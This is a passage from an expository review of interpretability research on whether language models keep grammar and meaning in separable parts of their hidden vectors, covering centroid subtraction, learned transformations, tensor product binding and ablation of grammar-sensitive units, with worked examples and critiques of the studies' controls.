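Subtracting the whole centroid every time, though simpler, adds a new direction to sentence vectors that have almost no component along the centroid. Acevedo and colleagues subtracted the vector of a Spanish translation from the vectors of sentences and their paraphrases, and the two sets became more alike because both had acquired the same new direction.

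The size of each part can be measured as its share of the vector's squared length. In the example, the squared length of **x** is 3² + 1² + 2² = 14. The component along **s** accounts for 8 of this, or 57%, and the component along **t** for 2, or 14%. The remaining 29% belongs to neither. In DeepSeek-V3, the two centroids of a sentence are close to perpendicular once the average of all sentences has been subtracted (their mean cosine is 0.1, where 0 is perpendicular and 1 is parallel). Together they account for at most about 40% of the squared length in the central layers. The syntax share is larger in the first layers, and the semantic share in the central ones.

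A single direction that has to represent everything a sentence means is likely to leave a large remainder. Sentence vectors may also contain much that is neither grammar nor meaning in the narrow sense. Squared length doesn't measure information, since a model can rely on a small component and not use a large one.

### Layers and training

A sentence has one hidden vector per token, so Acevedo and colleagues need a way to combine them. They either join the vectors of the last few tokens end to end, which keeps the word order, or average them, which loses it. To compare, say, the originals with the paraphrases, they look at neighbours. Suppose that the nearest neighbour of sentence 12 among the originals is sentence 40. They then rank all the paraphrases by their distance from paraphrase 12 and note the rank of paraphrase 40. If *r* is the average rank over all *N* sentences, taken in both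 directions, then

similarity = 1 − 2*r*/*N*.

For 2,000 sentences, two unrelated arrangements have an average rank of about 1,000, which gives a similarity of 0. An average rank of 100 gives a similarity of 0.9.

Sentences with the same template scored above 0.7 at every layer when the token vectors were joined, and above 0.4 when they were averaged. Paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones, and stayed high until the last layer. This paraphrase pattern varies between models. In Gemma3-12b, a much smaller model, the scores peaked earlier and then dipped.

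Removing a sentence's own semantic centroid sharply reduced the similarity between paraphrases, mostly in the central layers, and removing an unrelated sentence's centroid reduced it less. Removing the syntax centroid reduced the similarity between sentences with the same template, but the control was less reassuring. With joined token vectors, removing an unrelated template's centroid had a smaller effect only in the first and last layers. Acevedo and colleagues do not explain this control's strong effect in the middle layers.

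They also tracked the two shares through the training of Pythia-6.9b, whose developers published snapshots from the whole training run. Very early in training, the syntax centroids captured up to about half of the squared length, while the semantic share grew gradually later. This order fits the idea that a model needs structure before it can represent what a sentence means, but a template is only a sequence of word classes, so a model early in training could show the same peak after learning little more than which words are nouns and which are verbs. The early peak was also spread across the layers differently from the syntax share at the end of training, and nobody has explained why.

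### Is meaning more fragile than grammar?

The main test is whether removing one part leaves the other intact. When Acevedo and colleagues removed the semantic centroids, sentences with the same template stayed about as similar as before. Removing the syntax centroids made paraphrases clearly less similar, especially in the central layers, though much less than removing the semantic centroids did. This asymmetry fits Adger's view that meaning builds on structure. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that, if further studies confirm it, the autonomy of syntax could be a universal property of systems that represent language.

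They then ran two simpler tests. The first uses a linear classifier to identify a sentence's template. The second, paraphrase recall, compares a sentence with all the paraphrases and counts a success if the right one is among the three closest. The table gives the best result from any layer of DeepSeek-V3.

| Removed from the sentence vector | Template accuracy | Paraphrase recall |
|---|---|---|
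| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| An unrelated semantic centroid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| An unrelated syntax centroid | 0.81 | 0.85 |

This is the pattern of a double dissociation, at least for what a classifier and a search can recover. It also appears in Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b, where removing the syntax centroid lowers template accuracy to 0.01. But meaning is removed less completely than grammar, since the search still finds the right paraphrase two times out of three after the removal. Removing meaning more thoroughly might also damage the information about grammar.

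The collapse of template accuracy is also weaker evidence than it appears. Acevedo and colleagues trained the classifier on intact vectors and tested it on vectors from which they had removed the correct template's centroid. A linear classifier gives each template a score, which probably depends heavily on how far the vector extends along that template's centroid. Removing the centroid takes away most of the correct template's score and leaves the other 95 scores roughly unchanged, so the classifier tends to choose a wrong template. A classifier trained on the altered vectors might still recover the template, perhaps by detecting which centroid is missing. The result shows that the classifier depended on the centroid direction, but not that the rest of the vector contains no information about grammar.

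### Why removing syntax both hurts and helps

Removing the syntax centroid makes paraphrases less similar by the neighbour measure, but it raises recall in the search for a sentence's paraphrase from 0.85 to 0.90. In Gemma3-12b the rise is larger, from 0.55 to 0.64. Acevedo and colleagues note the increase but don't explain it. If removing syntax damaged a sentence's meaning, we would expect recall to fall.

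Removing the structural part of a sentence's vector improves recall because a sentence and its paraphrase have different structures by design, so the structural part pulls the search towards the wrong candidates. Suppose the first unit encodes structure and the other two encode topic. An active sentence has the vector (2, 1, 0), its passive paraphrase has (−2, 1, 0), and an active sentence on another topic has (2, 0, 1). The cosine of the original with its paraphrase is −0.6, and with the unrelated sentence it is 0.8, so the search picks the unrelated sentence. Removing the structure from the original leaves (0, 1, 0), whose cosine is 0.45 with the paraphrase and 0 with the unrelated sentence.

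Acevedo and colleagues suggest that similarity drops because removing syntax also removes information that matters to meaning, such as each noun's position relative to the verb. Recall could still rise if this were true, because the wrong candidates are mostly about other topics and the model can find the right paraphrase from its topic alone. To reveal the loss, the candidates would have to include pairs such as "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog".

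Another possible explanation doesn't involve any loss of meaning. The neighbour measure checks whether a sentence's neighbours correspond to its paraphrase's neighbours, without comparing the sentence and its paraphrase directly. The paraphrases come from ChatGPT, which may well rewrite sentences with the same template in the same way, for instance by making them all passive. Two such originals would then be neighbours because they share one structure, and their paraphrases because they share another. The measure would count this as agreement in meaning, and removing the syntax centroids would reduce it. A simple control would be to pair each sentence with the paraphrase of a different sentence that has the same template. Any similarity that remained would be due to structure. The published control shuffles all the sentences regardless of template, so it can't separate structure from meaning.

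The syntax centroids may also contain some meaning. In the examples above, the template with a pronoun, a modal verb and an adverb produces sentences about people deliberately doing something in a certain manner. Averaging cancels what differs between the sentences, such as the rules, the items and the newcomers, but keeps the person, the action and the manner, which they share. Goldberg's account of sentence patterns would predict this. The asymmetry on the neighbour measure therefore has at least three explanations, only one of which is that meaning depends on an autonomous syntax.

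### Training a transformation to find structure

Averaging gives one direction for each template and one for each sentence's meaning. With about 2,000 sentences, the semantic centroids could together span a large part of the space, including directions that encode grammar in other sentences. Removing an unrelated semantic centroid did not reduce template accuracy, which is some evidence against this. But directly testing whether grammar and meaning occupy separate subspaces requires a single transformation that works for all sentences.

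Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, trained such a transformation for structure alone. They used BERT to rewrite 150,000 Wikipedia sentences, masking the content words one at a time and replacing each with one of BERT's 30 most likely suggestions of the same word class. For example, "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" became "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created". They mostly studied ELMo, a 2018 language model that is not a transformer. They used a single matrix, *f*, to reduce the 2,048 numbers they took from ELMo for each word to 75.

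The training uses pairs of words and represents the pair *x*, *y* by the difference *f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*). An anchor pair *A* comes from one sentence, a positive pair *P* from the same two positions in a rewritten version, and a negative pair *N* from a sentence with a different origin. The triplet loss is

exp(*d*(*A*, *P*)) / [exp(*d*(*A*, *P*)) + exp(*d*(*A*, *N*))],

where *d* is one minus the cosine, so it is 0 for vectors in the same direction and 1 for perpendicular ones. If *d*(*A*, *P*) is 0.2 and *d*(*A*, *N*) is 0.8, the loss is 0.35. With the distances swapped, it is 0.65. Training lowers the loss by drawing structurally matched pairs together and pushing others apart. As the negative pair, Ravfogel and colleagues always chose the closest one available from another group. Such a pair often resembles the anchor in its words, so the matrix can't succeed by matching vocabulary.

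After the transformation, the share of words whose nearest neighbour was another occurrence of the same word fell from 73.6% to 28.4%. The share of neighbours with the same grammatical role, such as subject or object, rose from 58.0% to 69.9%. To check that the training had not created this structure by itself, the researchers trained another matrix on a version of ELMo with random weights, and the share with the same role was only 46.1%. A parser trained on as few as 50 annotated sentences also did better with the 75 numbers than with the full ELMo vectors. The study has no matching transformation for meaning, so it provides only half of a dissociation. It also doesn't test how much grammar remains in the part of the vector that the matrix discards.

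### Permutations, rotations and invertible maps

Saha and colleagues train one transformation to isolate both parts at once. They multiply the hidden vector **h** by a square matrix **Q** and divide the result into three blocks:

**Qh** = (**z**_syntax, **z**_semantics, **z**_rest).

The third block holds whatever belongs to neither. What the experiment can show depends on which matrices are allowed, and they compare three families.

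A permutation only changes the order of the units. If it separates grammar from meaning, the two already occupy different units, which Saha and colleagues call unit-level modularity. An orthogonal matrix rotates the space without changing lengths or angles. For example, rotating the first section's two-unit vector (*n* + *t*, *n* − *t*) by 45 degrees puts *n* on one axis and *t* on the other. If a rotation separates grammar from meaning but a permutation does not, the two occupy perpendicular subspaces spread across the same units.

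An invertible matrix may also stretch and shear the space, as long as no information is lost. Suppose that two units hold (*n* + *t*, *t*), where *n* is number and *t* is topic. The second unit gives topic, and the first minus the second gives number. The directions for reading them, (0, 1) and (1, −1), are not perpendicular, so no rotation can isolate both. An invertible matrix can isolate both by subtracting the second unit from the first. Separability by an invertible matrix is called linear modularity. Every permutation matrix is orthogonal and every orthogonal matrix is invertible, so the strictest of the three families that succeeds indicates how neatly the model keeps the two kinds of information apart.

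To train **Q**, Saha and colleagues give each sentence *i* two partners, a paraphrase and a sentence with the same grammatical template but other words. The loss for the syntax block is the average over all sentences of

−log [exp(sim(**z**ᵢ, **z**ᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ)/τ)].

Here **z**ᵢ is the syntax block of the sentence and **z**ᵢ⁺ is that of its structural partner. The sum runs over other sentences, sim measures how similar two vectors are, and the constant τ sets how much the most similar sentences dominate the sum. This contrastive loss falls when a sentence is closer to its partner than to the rest. The semantic block has the same loss with the paraphrase as partner, and training minimises the sum of the two losses. Meaning in the syntax block would make a sentence less similar to its structural partner, which is about something else, so training discourages this but doesn't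 rule it out.

The training data are 3,900 sentence pairs from a Microsoft collection of paraphrases, plus structural partners written by Gemini. The test uses 627 other sentences. To test for syntax, the researchers mix one structural partner with 70 paraphrases of the same sentence and check whether the partner comes out as the nearest neighbour. To test for semantics, they mix one paraphrase with 70 structural partners. The syntactic selectivity is then

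(*a* − *b*)/*a*,

where *a* is the accuracy of the syntax block on the syntax test and *b* is that of the semantic block on the same test. If the syntax block finds the structural partner 80% of the time and the semantic block 5% of the time, the selectivity is 0.94. Semantic selectivity is defined in the same way with the roles exchanged.

| Model | Kind of matrix | Syntactic selectivity | Semantic selectivity |
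|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | Permutation | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.95 | 0.56 |
| | Invertible | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Pythia 410M | Permutation | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| | Invertible | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Permutation | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| | Orthogonal | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| | Invertible | 0.95 | 0.79 |

(The Pythia 410M figures are labeled GPT-2 XL in the paper's main text, but Pythia 410M in both the table's caption and the fuller table in the appendix.) In all three models, most of the gain comes from allowing rotations. Stretching and shearing add little for syntax and, in Pythia 410M, nothing for semantics. So grammar and meaning share units but lie largely along perpendicular directions, which is consistent with the nearly perpendicular centroids in DeepSeek-V3.

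The evidence that permutations fail is slightly weaker than the evidence that rotations succeed. The units have too many orderings to try them all, so the researchers train a smooth approximation and round it to the nearest permutation. A better search might find an ordering that separates grammar from meaning more fully.

The distinction between units and subspaces also matters for studies of the brain. Caucheteux and colleagues used their GPT-2 averages to predict the brain activity of 345 people listening to stories, and found that syntax and semantics involved widespread, shared areas rather than separate modules. Their analysis treats each small volume of a brain scan individually, much as a permutation treats each unit. Syntax and semantics could still be separate as patterns across many volumes, even if they overlap in individual ones.

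### From retrieval to behaviour

Selectivity is a ratio, so it does not measure how well the blocks work. Accuracies of 8% and 0.5% would give the same selectivity of 0.94 as accuracies of 80% and 5%. More importantly, Saha and colleagues test their language models only by searching for neighbours. They never delete the syntax block while a model is writing to see whether the text becomes ungrammatical but keeps its meaning.

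They did run such a test on small recurrent networks, which carry a hidden vector forward from one time step to the next. In one task, the network received evidence about motion and colour, together with a cue for which of the two to report. The intact networks were right 87% of the time on both. Deleting the motion subspace at every step lowered accuracy to 51% on motion but only to 84% on colour. Deleting the colour subspace lowered accuracy to 56% on colour and 85% on motion. The researchers' index is the smaller of the two intended drops minus the larger of the two unintended ones, which here is about 31 points minus 4, or roughly 0.28. Permutations and rotations scored close to zero on this task, so the division appeared only with a more general invertible matrix.

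In the same networks, the researchers found one direction that predicted the motion evidence and another that predicted the colour evidence, each accounting for about three quarters of the variation. Deleting either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point, so the networks evidently spread the information they used over more dimensions. This is a reason not to read too much into a syntax centroid, which is also a single direction for any given sentence. Acevedo and colleagues also did not intervene while a model was generating text, so it is unknown whether DeepSeek-V3 relies on its centroids when it writes.

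A flexible transformation could produce a division that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues checked for this. In the motion and colour networks, matrices trained on the true answers scored 0.26 on the index, compared with 0.01 for matrices trained on shuffled answers and about 0.001 for random matrices that stretched the space just as much. When one task contained the whole of another, the method found almost no division. In an image model, training on shuffled labels gave selectivities near zero. These are good controls, but there are none for the language models, where grammar and meaning are harder to define than motion and colour.

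Shared words are a particular concern in the language experiments. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often share words, so the semantic block may partly be detecting vocabulary. In their example, nearly every paraphrase of a sentence about libraries contains "library" and "books". They consider the syntax result more striking, because structural partners rarely have the same token in the same position. But their examples include "Dolphins navigate through echoes in their brains when hunting" and "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting", which share "through", "in their" and "when" in the same order. A count by position can miss such matches, because splitting one word into two tokens shifts every token after it. The syntax block might therefore be detecting a sequence of prepositions and other small words instead of sentence structure. Partners with the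 same structure but different prepositions and conjunctions would test this.

### Separation at every layer

Saha and colleagues trained their transformations mainly on the second-to-last layer. When they repeated the experiment on other layers of GPT-2 XL, both selectivities stayed high throughout. In DeepSeek-V3, however, paraphrases have little in common in the early layers, and the semantic centroids matter most in the middle ones. The models differ greatly in size and age, but the difference in methods alone could explain much of the discrepancy.

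One difference is which tokens the studies use. Acevedo and colleagues represent a sentence by its last three tokens when they compare paraphrases. "We must carefully observe the rules" ends in "observe the rules", and its paraphrase ends in "followed with care". These endings share no words, so their vectors can only become similar after attention heads bring in information from the rest of the sentence. Some of the rise in semantic similarity must reflect this movement of information. Saha and colleagues average over all the tokens. Both sentences contain "must" and "rules", so their averages share some content even before the first layer.

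The two studies also measure different quantities. The neighbour measure and the shares of squared length depend on how much of the model's original vector represents meaning. If meaning makes up a small part of an early layer, grammar will determine which sentences are neighbours, and paraphrases will score low. A trained transformation can pick out that small part and discard the rest, and selectivity compares the blocks regardless of how much of the vector they represent. Meaning can therefore make up little of an early layer and still lie along directions that don't encode grammar.

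Finally, each layer has its own transformation. High selectivity throughout GPT-2 XL shows that some division between grammar and meaning exists at every layer, but the directions that encode them may differ from layer to layer. Removing grammar from the vectors of a whole model might therefore require a separate transformation for every layer. Testing one layer's transformation on the next layer's vectors would settle this, but neither study reports such a test.

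## How words are tied to their grammatical positions

Language models give different vectors to sentences such as "The actor will see the chef" and "The chef will see the actor", which have the same words and structure but different meanings. The vectors would be identical if each were just a grammar part, which depends on the structure, plus a word part, which adds up the meanings of the words. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to reconstruct sentences like "The spy helped the poet" from a language model's hidden vector for the full stop alone. Any noun could be subject or object, yet the network reproduced the test sentences perfectly for seven language models, at all five layers tested in each.

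The second part could instead represent the meaning of the whole sentence rather than its separate words. The semantic centroids of the previous section work this way, since the actor does the seeing in every translation of the first sentence. The sum then works, but the meaning part has to record which noun does the seeing, so it contains information about positions as well as words.

### Fillers, roles and binding

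Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. In 1990, Paul Smolensky proposed a solution called the tensor product representation. It describes a sentence as a set of pairs, each with a filler (here a word) and a role (its position). Researchers can choose the roles in different ways. In *Basic Reasoning with Tensor Product Representations* (2016), for example, the role of a symbol in a string is its place counted from the left. For the actor and the chef, the natural roles are subject, verb and object.

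Each filler has a vector **f** and each role a vector **r**. Binding multiplies every entry of **f** by every entry of **r**, which gives a matrix, **f** **r**ᵀ. The representation of the sentence is the sum of these matrices:

**M** = **f**₁**r**₁ᵀ + **f**₂**r**₂ᵀ + … + **f**ₙ**r**ₙ᷊ᵀ.

Suppose *actor* is (1, 2), *chef* is (3, 1), the subject role is (1, 0) and the object role is (1, 1). We can leave out the verb, which is the same in both sentences. The product for the actor as subject has the rows (1, 0) and (2, 0), and the product for the chef as object has the rows (3, 3) and (1, 1).

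| | The actor will see the chef | The chef will see the actor |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the word vectors | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
| Sum of the role vectors | (2, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Matrix **M**, first row | (4, 3) | (4, 1) |
| Matrix **M**, second row | (3, 1) | (3, 2) |

The two sentences have the same sum but different matrices. To recover the word in a given position, we multiply **M** by that role's unbinding vector **u**. This vector has a dot product of 1 with its own role vector and 0 with all the others, so the other words drop out. For the subject, **u** is (1, −1), and multiplying gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), or *actor*, for the first sentence and (4 − 1, 3 − 2) = (3, 1), or *chef*, for the second. Unbinding is exact as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others.

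### Fitting the formula to language models

A hidden vector is a list of numbers rather than a matrix, so Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, add one more step:

**h** = **W** vec(**M**) + **b**.

Here vec writes out the entries of the matrix as a single list, and **W** and **b** are the same for every sentence. Zhang and McCoy generated all 29,645 sentences of the form "the … will … the …" from 77 occupations and five verbs (see, help, visit, teach and call). They ran each sentence through a model, kept the resulting vector, and trained the word vectors, the role vectors, **W** and **b** to bring the formula's output as close as possible to the model's. They did not change the model.

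Zhang and McCoy measured the fit on unseen sentences as the share of variation in the vectors that the formula explains. It was 0.90 to 0.94 for three embedding models, which developers train to turn a whole text into one vector for searching. It was lower for the full-stop vectors of three language models, at 0.71 for Qwen3-8B, 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B. They suggest that this is because those vectors were not trained to represent sentences. The formula also treats each word's contribution as independent of the others, so it can't explain anything specific to a combination, such as how plausible it is for a judge to teach a spy.

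A good fit alone does not show that the models combine words with roles systematically. The formula has 82 words and three roles, while the word vectors have at least 128 entries and the role vectors have four. **W** could therefore give every combination its own arbitrary vector, so that "actor as subject" and "actor as object" have nothing in common. To test this, Zhang and McCoy retrained the formula without seven of the nouns in subject position and seven others in object position. On sentences containing the missing combinations, it still accounted for 0.95 of the variation in the embedding models, compared with 0.97 on other test sentences. This is much better evidence for binding, because the formula could predict "coach as subject" only from its training on *coach* as an object and on other subjects.

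McCoy and colleagues ran a similar test on the full-stop vectors of their seven language models. They fed the formula's output to the network that reconstructs sentences and counted exact reconstructions. Without systematic binding, the best one could do is place *n* unfamiliar combinations at random, which succeeds once in *n*! attempts, or one time in six for three words. The formula did substantially better than chance for all seven models.

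### Deriving probes, SAE features and patching

If hidden vectors have this form, researchers should be able to calculate the results of other interpretability methods from it. A linear probe for the subject, for example, amounts to undoing **W**, unbinding the subject role, and comparing the result with each word vector. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix. Zhang and McCoy built such probes without further training. For ModernBERT, an embedding model, the calculated subject probe identified the right noun out of 77 in 90% of sentences, compared with 99% for a trained probe. For the other two models they tabulate, the calculated probes were all above 98%. Probes for subject and object use the same word vectors and differ only in the role they unbind, so directions that look unrelated when researchers train each probe separately may share parts.

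Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the linear directions in a model trained on the board game Othello are built from shared parts. Ordinary probes need 192 directions to read the board, one for each of the three possible states of each of the 64 squares. Lee and colleagues replaced these probes with square vectors, state vectors and a binding matrix, from which they could recover the originals. When they swapped the state bound to a square, the model's predicted moves changed to match the altered board almost without error.

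An SAE feature can be calculated from the same formula by unbinding a role and measuring how strongly the result matches one word. This gives 159 features, one for each noun as subject, each noun as object and each verb. SAEs with these calculated features reconstructed 0.92 to 0.99 of the variation in the vectors. In at least 95% of comparisons, a feature was more active on a sentence that contained its word in its role than on one that did not. The features of ordinary trained SAEs averaged 73 to 98%, depending on the model, but the comparison favours the calculated features because Zhang and McCoy supplied their labels in advance. The reconstruction scores are also weak evidence for binding, because an SAE starts from the model's own vector, while the formula starts from the words alone. This is why the SAE for Qwen3-8B can reach 0.99 although the formula behind it reaches only 0.71.

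The third method, activation patching, is an intervention. Researchers run a model on two prompts, copy a hidden vector from one run into the other, and see how far the answer changes. After "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", the model should continue with "actor". The other prompt has "linguist" in place of "actor". According to the formula, the vectors of the two prompts differ by

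**W** vec((**f**_linguist − **f**_actor) **r**_subjectᵀ),

so one run can be replaced by a calculation. Across all layers and token positions of the three language models, the effects of calculated and ordinary patching correlated above 0.999. This shows that the formula predicts differences that matter to the model's behaviour. But the experiment only exchanges one subject for another, and doesn't move a word to a new position.

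All these results come from a single sentence pattern, and Zhang and McCoy specified the roles themselves. A good fit to the formula can show that subject and object work as categories, but not that they are the right ones. It also doesn't establish which kind of binding the model uses. *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018), an earlier study of recurrent networks, found that multiplying word and role vectors entry by entry worked about as well as the full product once the vectors had 60 entries.

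### Grammatical role or word order?

In "the … will … the …", the subject is always the second word and the object always the sixth, so a role could be a grammatical function or just a position in the sequence. To distinguish these explanations, McCoy and colleagues used sentences of varying structure, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer". They defined roles either by the distance from both ends of the sentence or by the path through the dependency tree. The distance-based roles approximated the full-stop vectors clearly better. These vectors seem to store mainly a sequence of words, from which the grammar can be recovered.

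When GPT-OSS-20B had to use the grammar, by contrast, roles such as "adjective describing the object" worked best. McCoy and colleagues had the model make sentences passive, change their tense or turn them into questions, and approximated the vectors of every token in the sentence at every layer. The model did nearly as well with the approximations as with its own vectors.

The researchers then edited the roles of words. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted *polite* bound to its old role and added *polite* bound to the subject. The model then behaved as if the input had been "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Edits that moved an adjective worked 98% of the time, and edits that moved a whole prepositional phrase worked 89% of the time. Edits that followed word order but ignored sentence structure mostly failed. Editing a word's own vectors was usually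 enough to change the word, but changing its role also required editing the vectors of other tokens. Deleting grammar at one token would therefore probably leave traces of it at others.

### How much of the vector is binding?

Models can represent who did what to whom even when it has little effect on how similar their sentence vectors are. In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared each of 94 sentences, such as "The lawyer saved the author", with a passive version, "The author was saved by the lawyer", and a reversed one, "The author saved the lawyer". People rated the passive version as more similar to the original, but in BERT, GPT-2, Llama 2 and Persimmon, the reversed version's vector was more similar.

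The binding formula offers an explanation. The matrices of a sentence and its reversal differ by

(**f**_actor − **f**_chef)(**r**_subject − **r**_object)ᵀ,

which is small if either the two words or the two roles have similar vectors. A passive version adds words and changes the order, which could easily make a larger difference.

Denning and colleagues also looked for role information in smaller sets of units. They gave a linear classifier the difference between two sentences' vectors and trained it to decide whether the same person was the agent in both. They found little evidence of role information, but the test is less sensitive than it seems. For example, two structures might each have one version where the man gives the milk and one where the woman does. Pairing a sentence of one structure with a sentence of the other gives four pairs, two with the same agent and two with different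 agents. A linear classifier's scores for the two matching pairs add up to the same total as its scores for the other two, so it can classify at most three of the four correctly, whatever the vectors contain. Denning and colleagues did find role information in some of BERT's attention heads. Together with the perfect reconstructions by McCoy and colleagues, this suggests that the information is present in the models but makes up a small share of the vector.

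### Can binding explain the centroid asymmetry?

The average of the two matrices in the example has the rows (4, 2) and (3, 1.5). The first sentence's matrix is this average plus a matrix with the rows (0, 1) and (0, −0.5), and the second sentence's is the average minus that same matrix. The average depends only on which words and roles occur, so who sees whom depends on whether we add or subtract the other matrix. That matrix doesn't belong to the words or the structure alone. If we count it as grammar, removing grammar also removes part of the meaning, but if we count it as meaning, the meaning part contains grammatical positions. If we discard it, the two sentences have the same matrix.

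In its simplest form, the binding formula conflicts with Acevedo and colleagues' suggestion that removing syntax centroids makes paraphrases less similar because it also removes the nouns' positions. If each noun is as likely to be subject as object, the contributions that depend on who does what cancel out when a template's sentences are averaged to get its centroid, so removing the centroid leaves them mostly in place.

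In the example, if *actor* and *chef* were the only nouns, the centroid would be the average matrix. Removing the component along it leaves the rows (−0.16, 0.92) and (−0.12, −0.56) for the first sentence and the same rows with opposite signs for the second. The cosine between the sentences falls from 0.93 to −1, so they become easier to tell apart. Using only two nouns exaggerates the effect, because their average also contains all the information about which words occur. With a larger vocabulary, removing the component would still preserve the difference between a sentence and its reversal if the role vectors were perpendicular and equally long. In a real model, **W** could distort these angles enough to lose some of that difference.

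The sentences in the centroid experiment were also poorly suited to detecting such a loss. They include "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "They were constantly monitored within the system", which can't be sensibly reversed. The neighbour measure compares about 2,000 sentences on many topics, so confusing an agent with a patient would seldom change which sentences are closest. Binding is a good reason to expect that grammar and meaning can't be fully separated, but it probably isn't the main cause of the measured asymmetry. Paraphrases that share a structure and templates that carry some meaning of their own are more likely causes.

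A direct test would use sets of three sentences like those in *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025), a system for testing embedding models that converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, swaps the participants, and generates a new sentence from the result. For example, "The snake bites the tiger" has a paraphrase, "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent", and a reversal, "The tiger bites the snake". If removing the syntax centroid deletes who did what to whom, the vectors of the original and the reversal should become almost identical. If it deletes only what sentences with that template share, the two vectors should stay distinct, and the paraphrase should move closer to the original relative to the reversal.

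## Which units and circuits do grammatical work and which handle meaning

Deleting a direction from a hidden vector takes information away from the later layers. Researchers can also disable parts of the model itself, such as a unit, an attention head or a connection between two components, and see what the model can no longer do. Disabling parts is closer to the brain injuries that gave neuropsychologists the idea of double dissociation.

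### Units that respond to grammatical errors

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Daria Kryvosheieva and colleagues looked for grammatical units in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They used the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, each of which tests one grammatical phenomenon. For each phenomenon, they recorded every unit's value at the last token of each sentence, ignored its sign, and compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences using the statistic

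*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂).

Here *m*₁ is the unit's average over *n*₁ grammatical sentences and *s*₁ is the standard deviation. The other three symbols are the same quantities for the ungrammatical sentences. The researchers selected the 1% of units with the highest *t* across all layers, or 870 units in Gemma-3-4B.

Dividing by the spread keeps the method from choosing units just because their values are large. A unit that averages 1.2 on 500 grammatical sentences and 1.0 on 500 ungrammatical ones, with a standard deviation of 0.5, has a *t* of 6.3. A unit that averages 52 and 50 on the same sentences, with a standard deviation of 20, has a *t* of 1.6, although the difference between its averages is ten times as large.

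To check that the selection was stable, the researchers split each set of sentence pairs in half and selected units from each half separately. Between 63% and 95% of the units were the same, depending on the phenomenon, compared with 1% for random selection. When they instead used only grammatical sentences and arbitrarily labelled half of them ungrammatical, the overlap fell to 1.03%, so the method does not return the same noisy units regardless of the contrast.

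They then set the selected units to zero and tested each model on pairs they had not used to select the units. Accuracy losses varied widely between models and were largest in Gemma and smallest in DeepSeek. Phenomena with a more stable set of units did not show significantly larger losses. As with probes, a unit can respond reliably to a grammatical error even if the model does not depend on that unit. The table gives the average loss in percentage points for different versions of the experiment.

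| Share of units replaced | New value | Loss, most responsive units | Loss, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
| 1% | Zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| 5% | Zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |
| 1% | Mean | 7.88 | 5.82 |

At 5%, zeroing any other units would have caused most of the same loss. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, object to zeroing units at all, because units seldom have a value of zero and the later layers therefore receive input unlike anything in training. They also point out that some units have values up to 20 times as large as others in their layer, and that merely rounding these values can wreck a model. They were criticizing an earlier study whose method for selecting units Kryvosheieva and colleagues adopted.

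The control with arbitrary labels shows that the method doesn't favour outliers as such. The selected 1% could still contain more outliers than a random 1%. A control with random units of similar size would settle this. Replacing the units with a mean is a weaker check than it sounds, because the researchers used a single mean for all units in all layers. In most of the models this mean was almost zero, and the results were nearly identical to those from setting the units to zero.

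### Agreement as a category of its own

No unit in any model was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was selected for 52. Different tests of agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") shared 69% of their units on average, and different tests of subject–verb agreement shared 40%. Between the three kinds of agreement in BLiMP, the overlap was 15 to 23%, compared with 6 to 8% between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Tests within other traditional categories did not share units in this way. Tests of quantifiers, for example, shared only 2% of their units with each other, slightly less than they shared with tests of other phenomena.

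The models therefore seem to have units for agreement and separate units for other phenomena, but no general grammar units. Agreement stands out less clearly as a category in other languages. In Gemma, different kinds of Russian agreement shared 22 to 26% of their units, compared with 16 to 19% between agreement and other phenomena. Different kinds of Chinese agreement shared at most 2.5%. One kind is the match between a noun and its classifier, a word that Chinese requires after a number and that depends on meaning, such as whether the thing is alive and what shape it has. The units for classifiers overlapped with those for other Chinese agreement by only 0.54%, less than chance.

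The researchers tested whether the English agreement units also respond to meaning by replacing a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with another of similar length and frequency. They checked by hand that the new sentences were still grammatical, then selected the units that best distinguished the new sentences from the originals. These units overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. Different kinds of agreement overlap with each other somewhat more than this, so the researchers conclude that agreement units mainly capture grammar. But 13.33% is about twice the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar, so some of the "agreement" units may respond to any word that doesn't fit its context.

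This comparison concerns only which units respond. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test performance on any task about meaning after removing the agreement units, so half of the evidence for a double dissociation is missing.

### Damage modelled on aphasia

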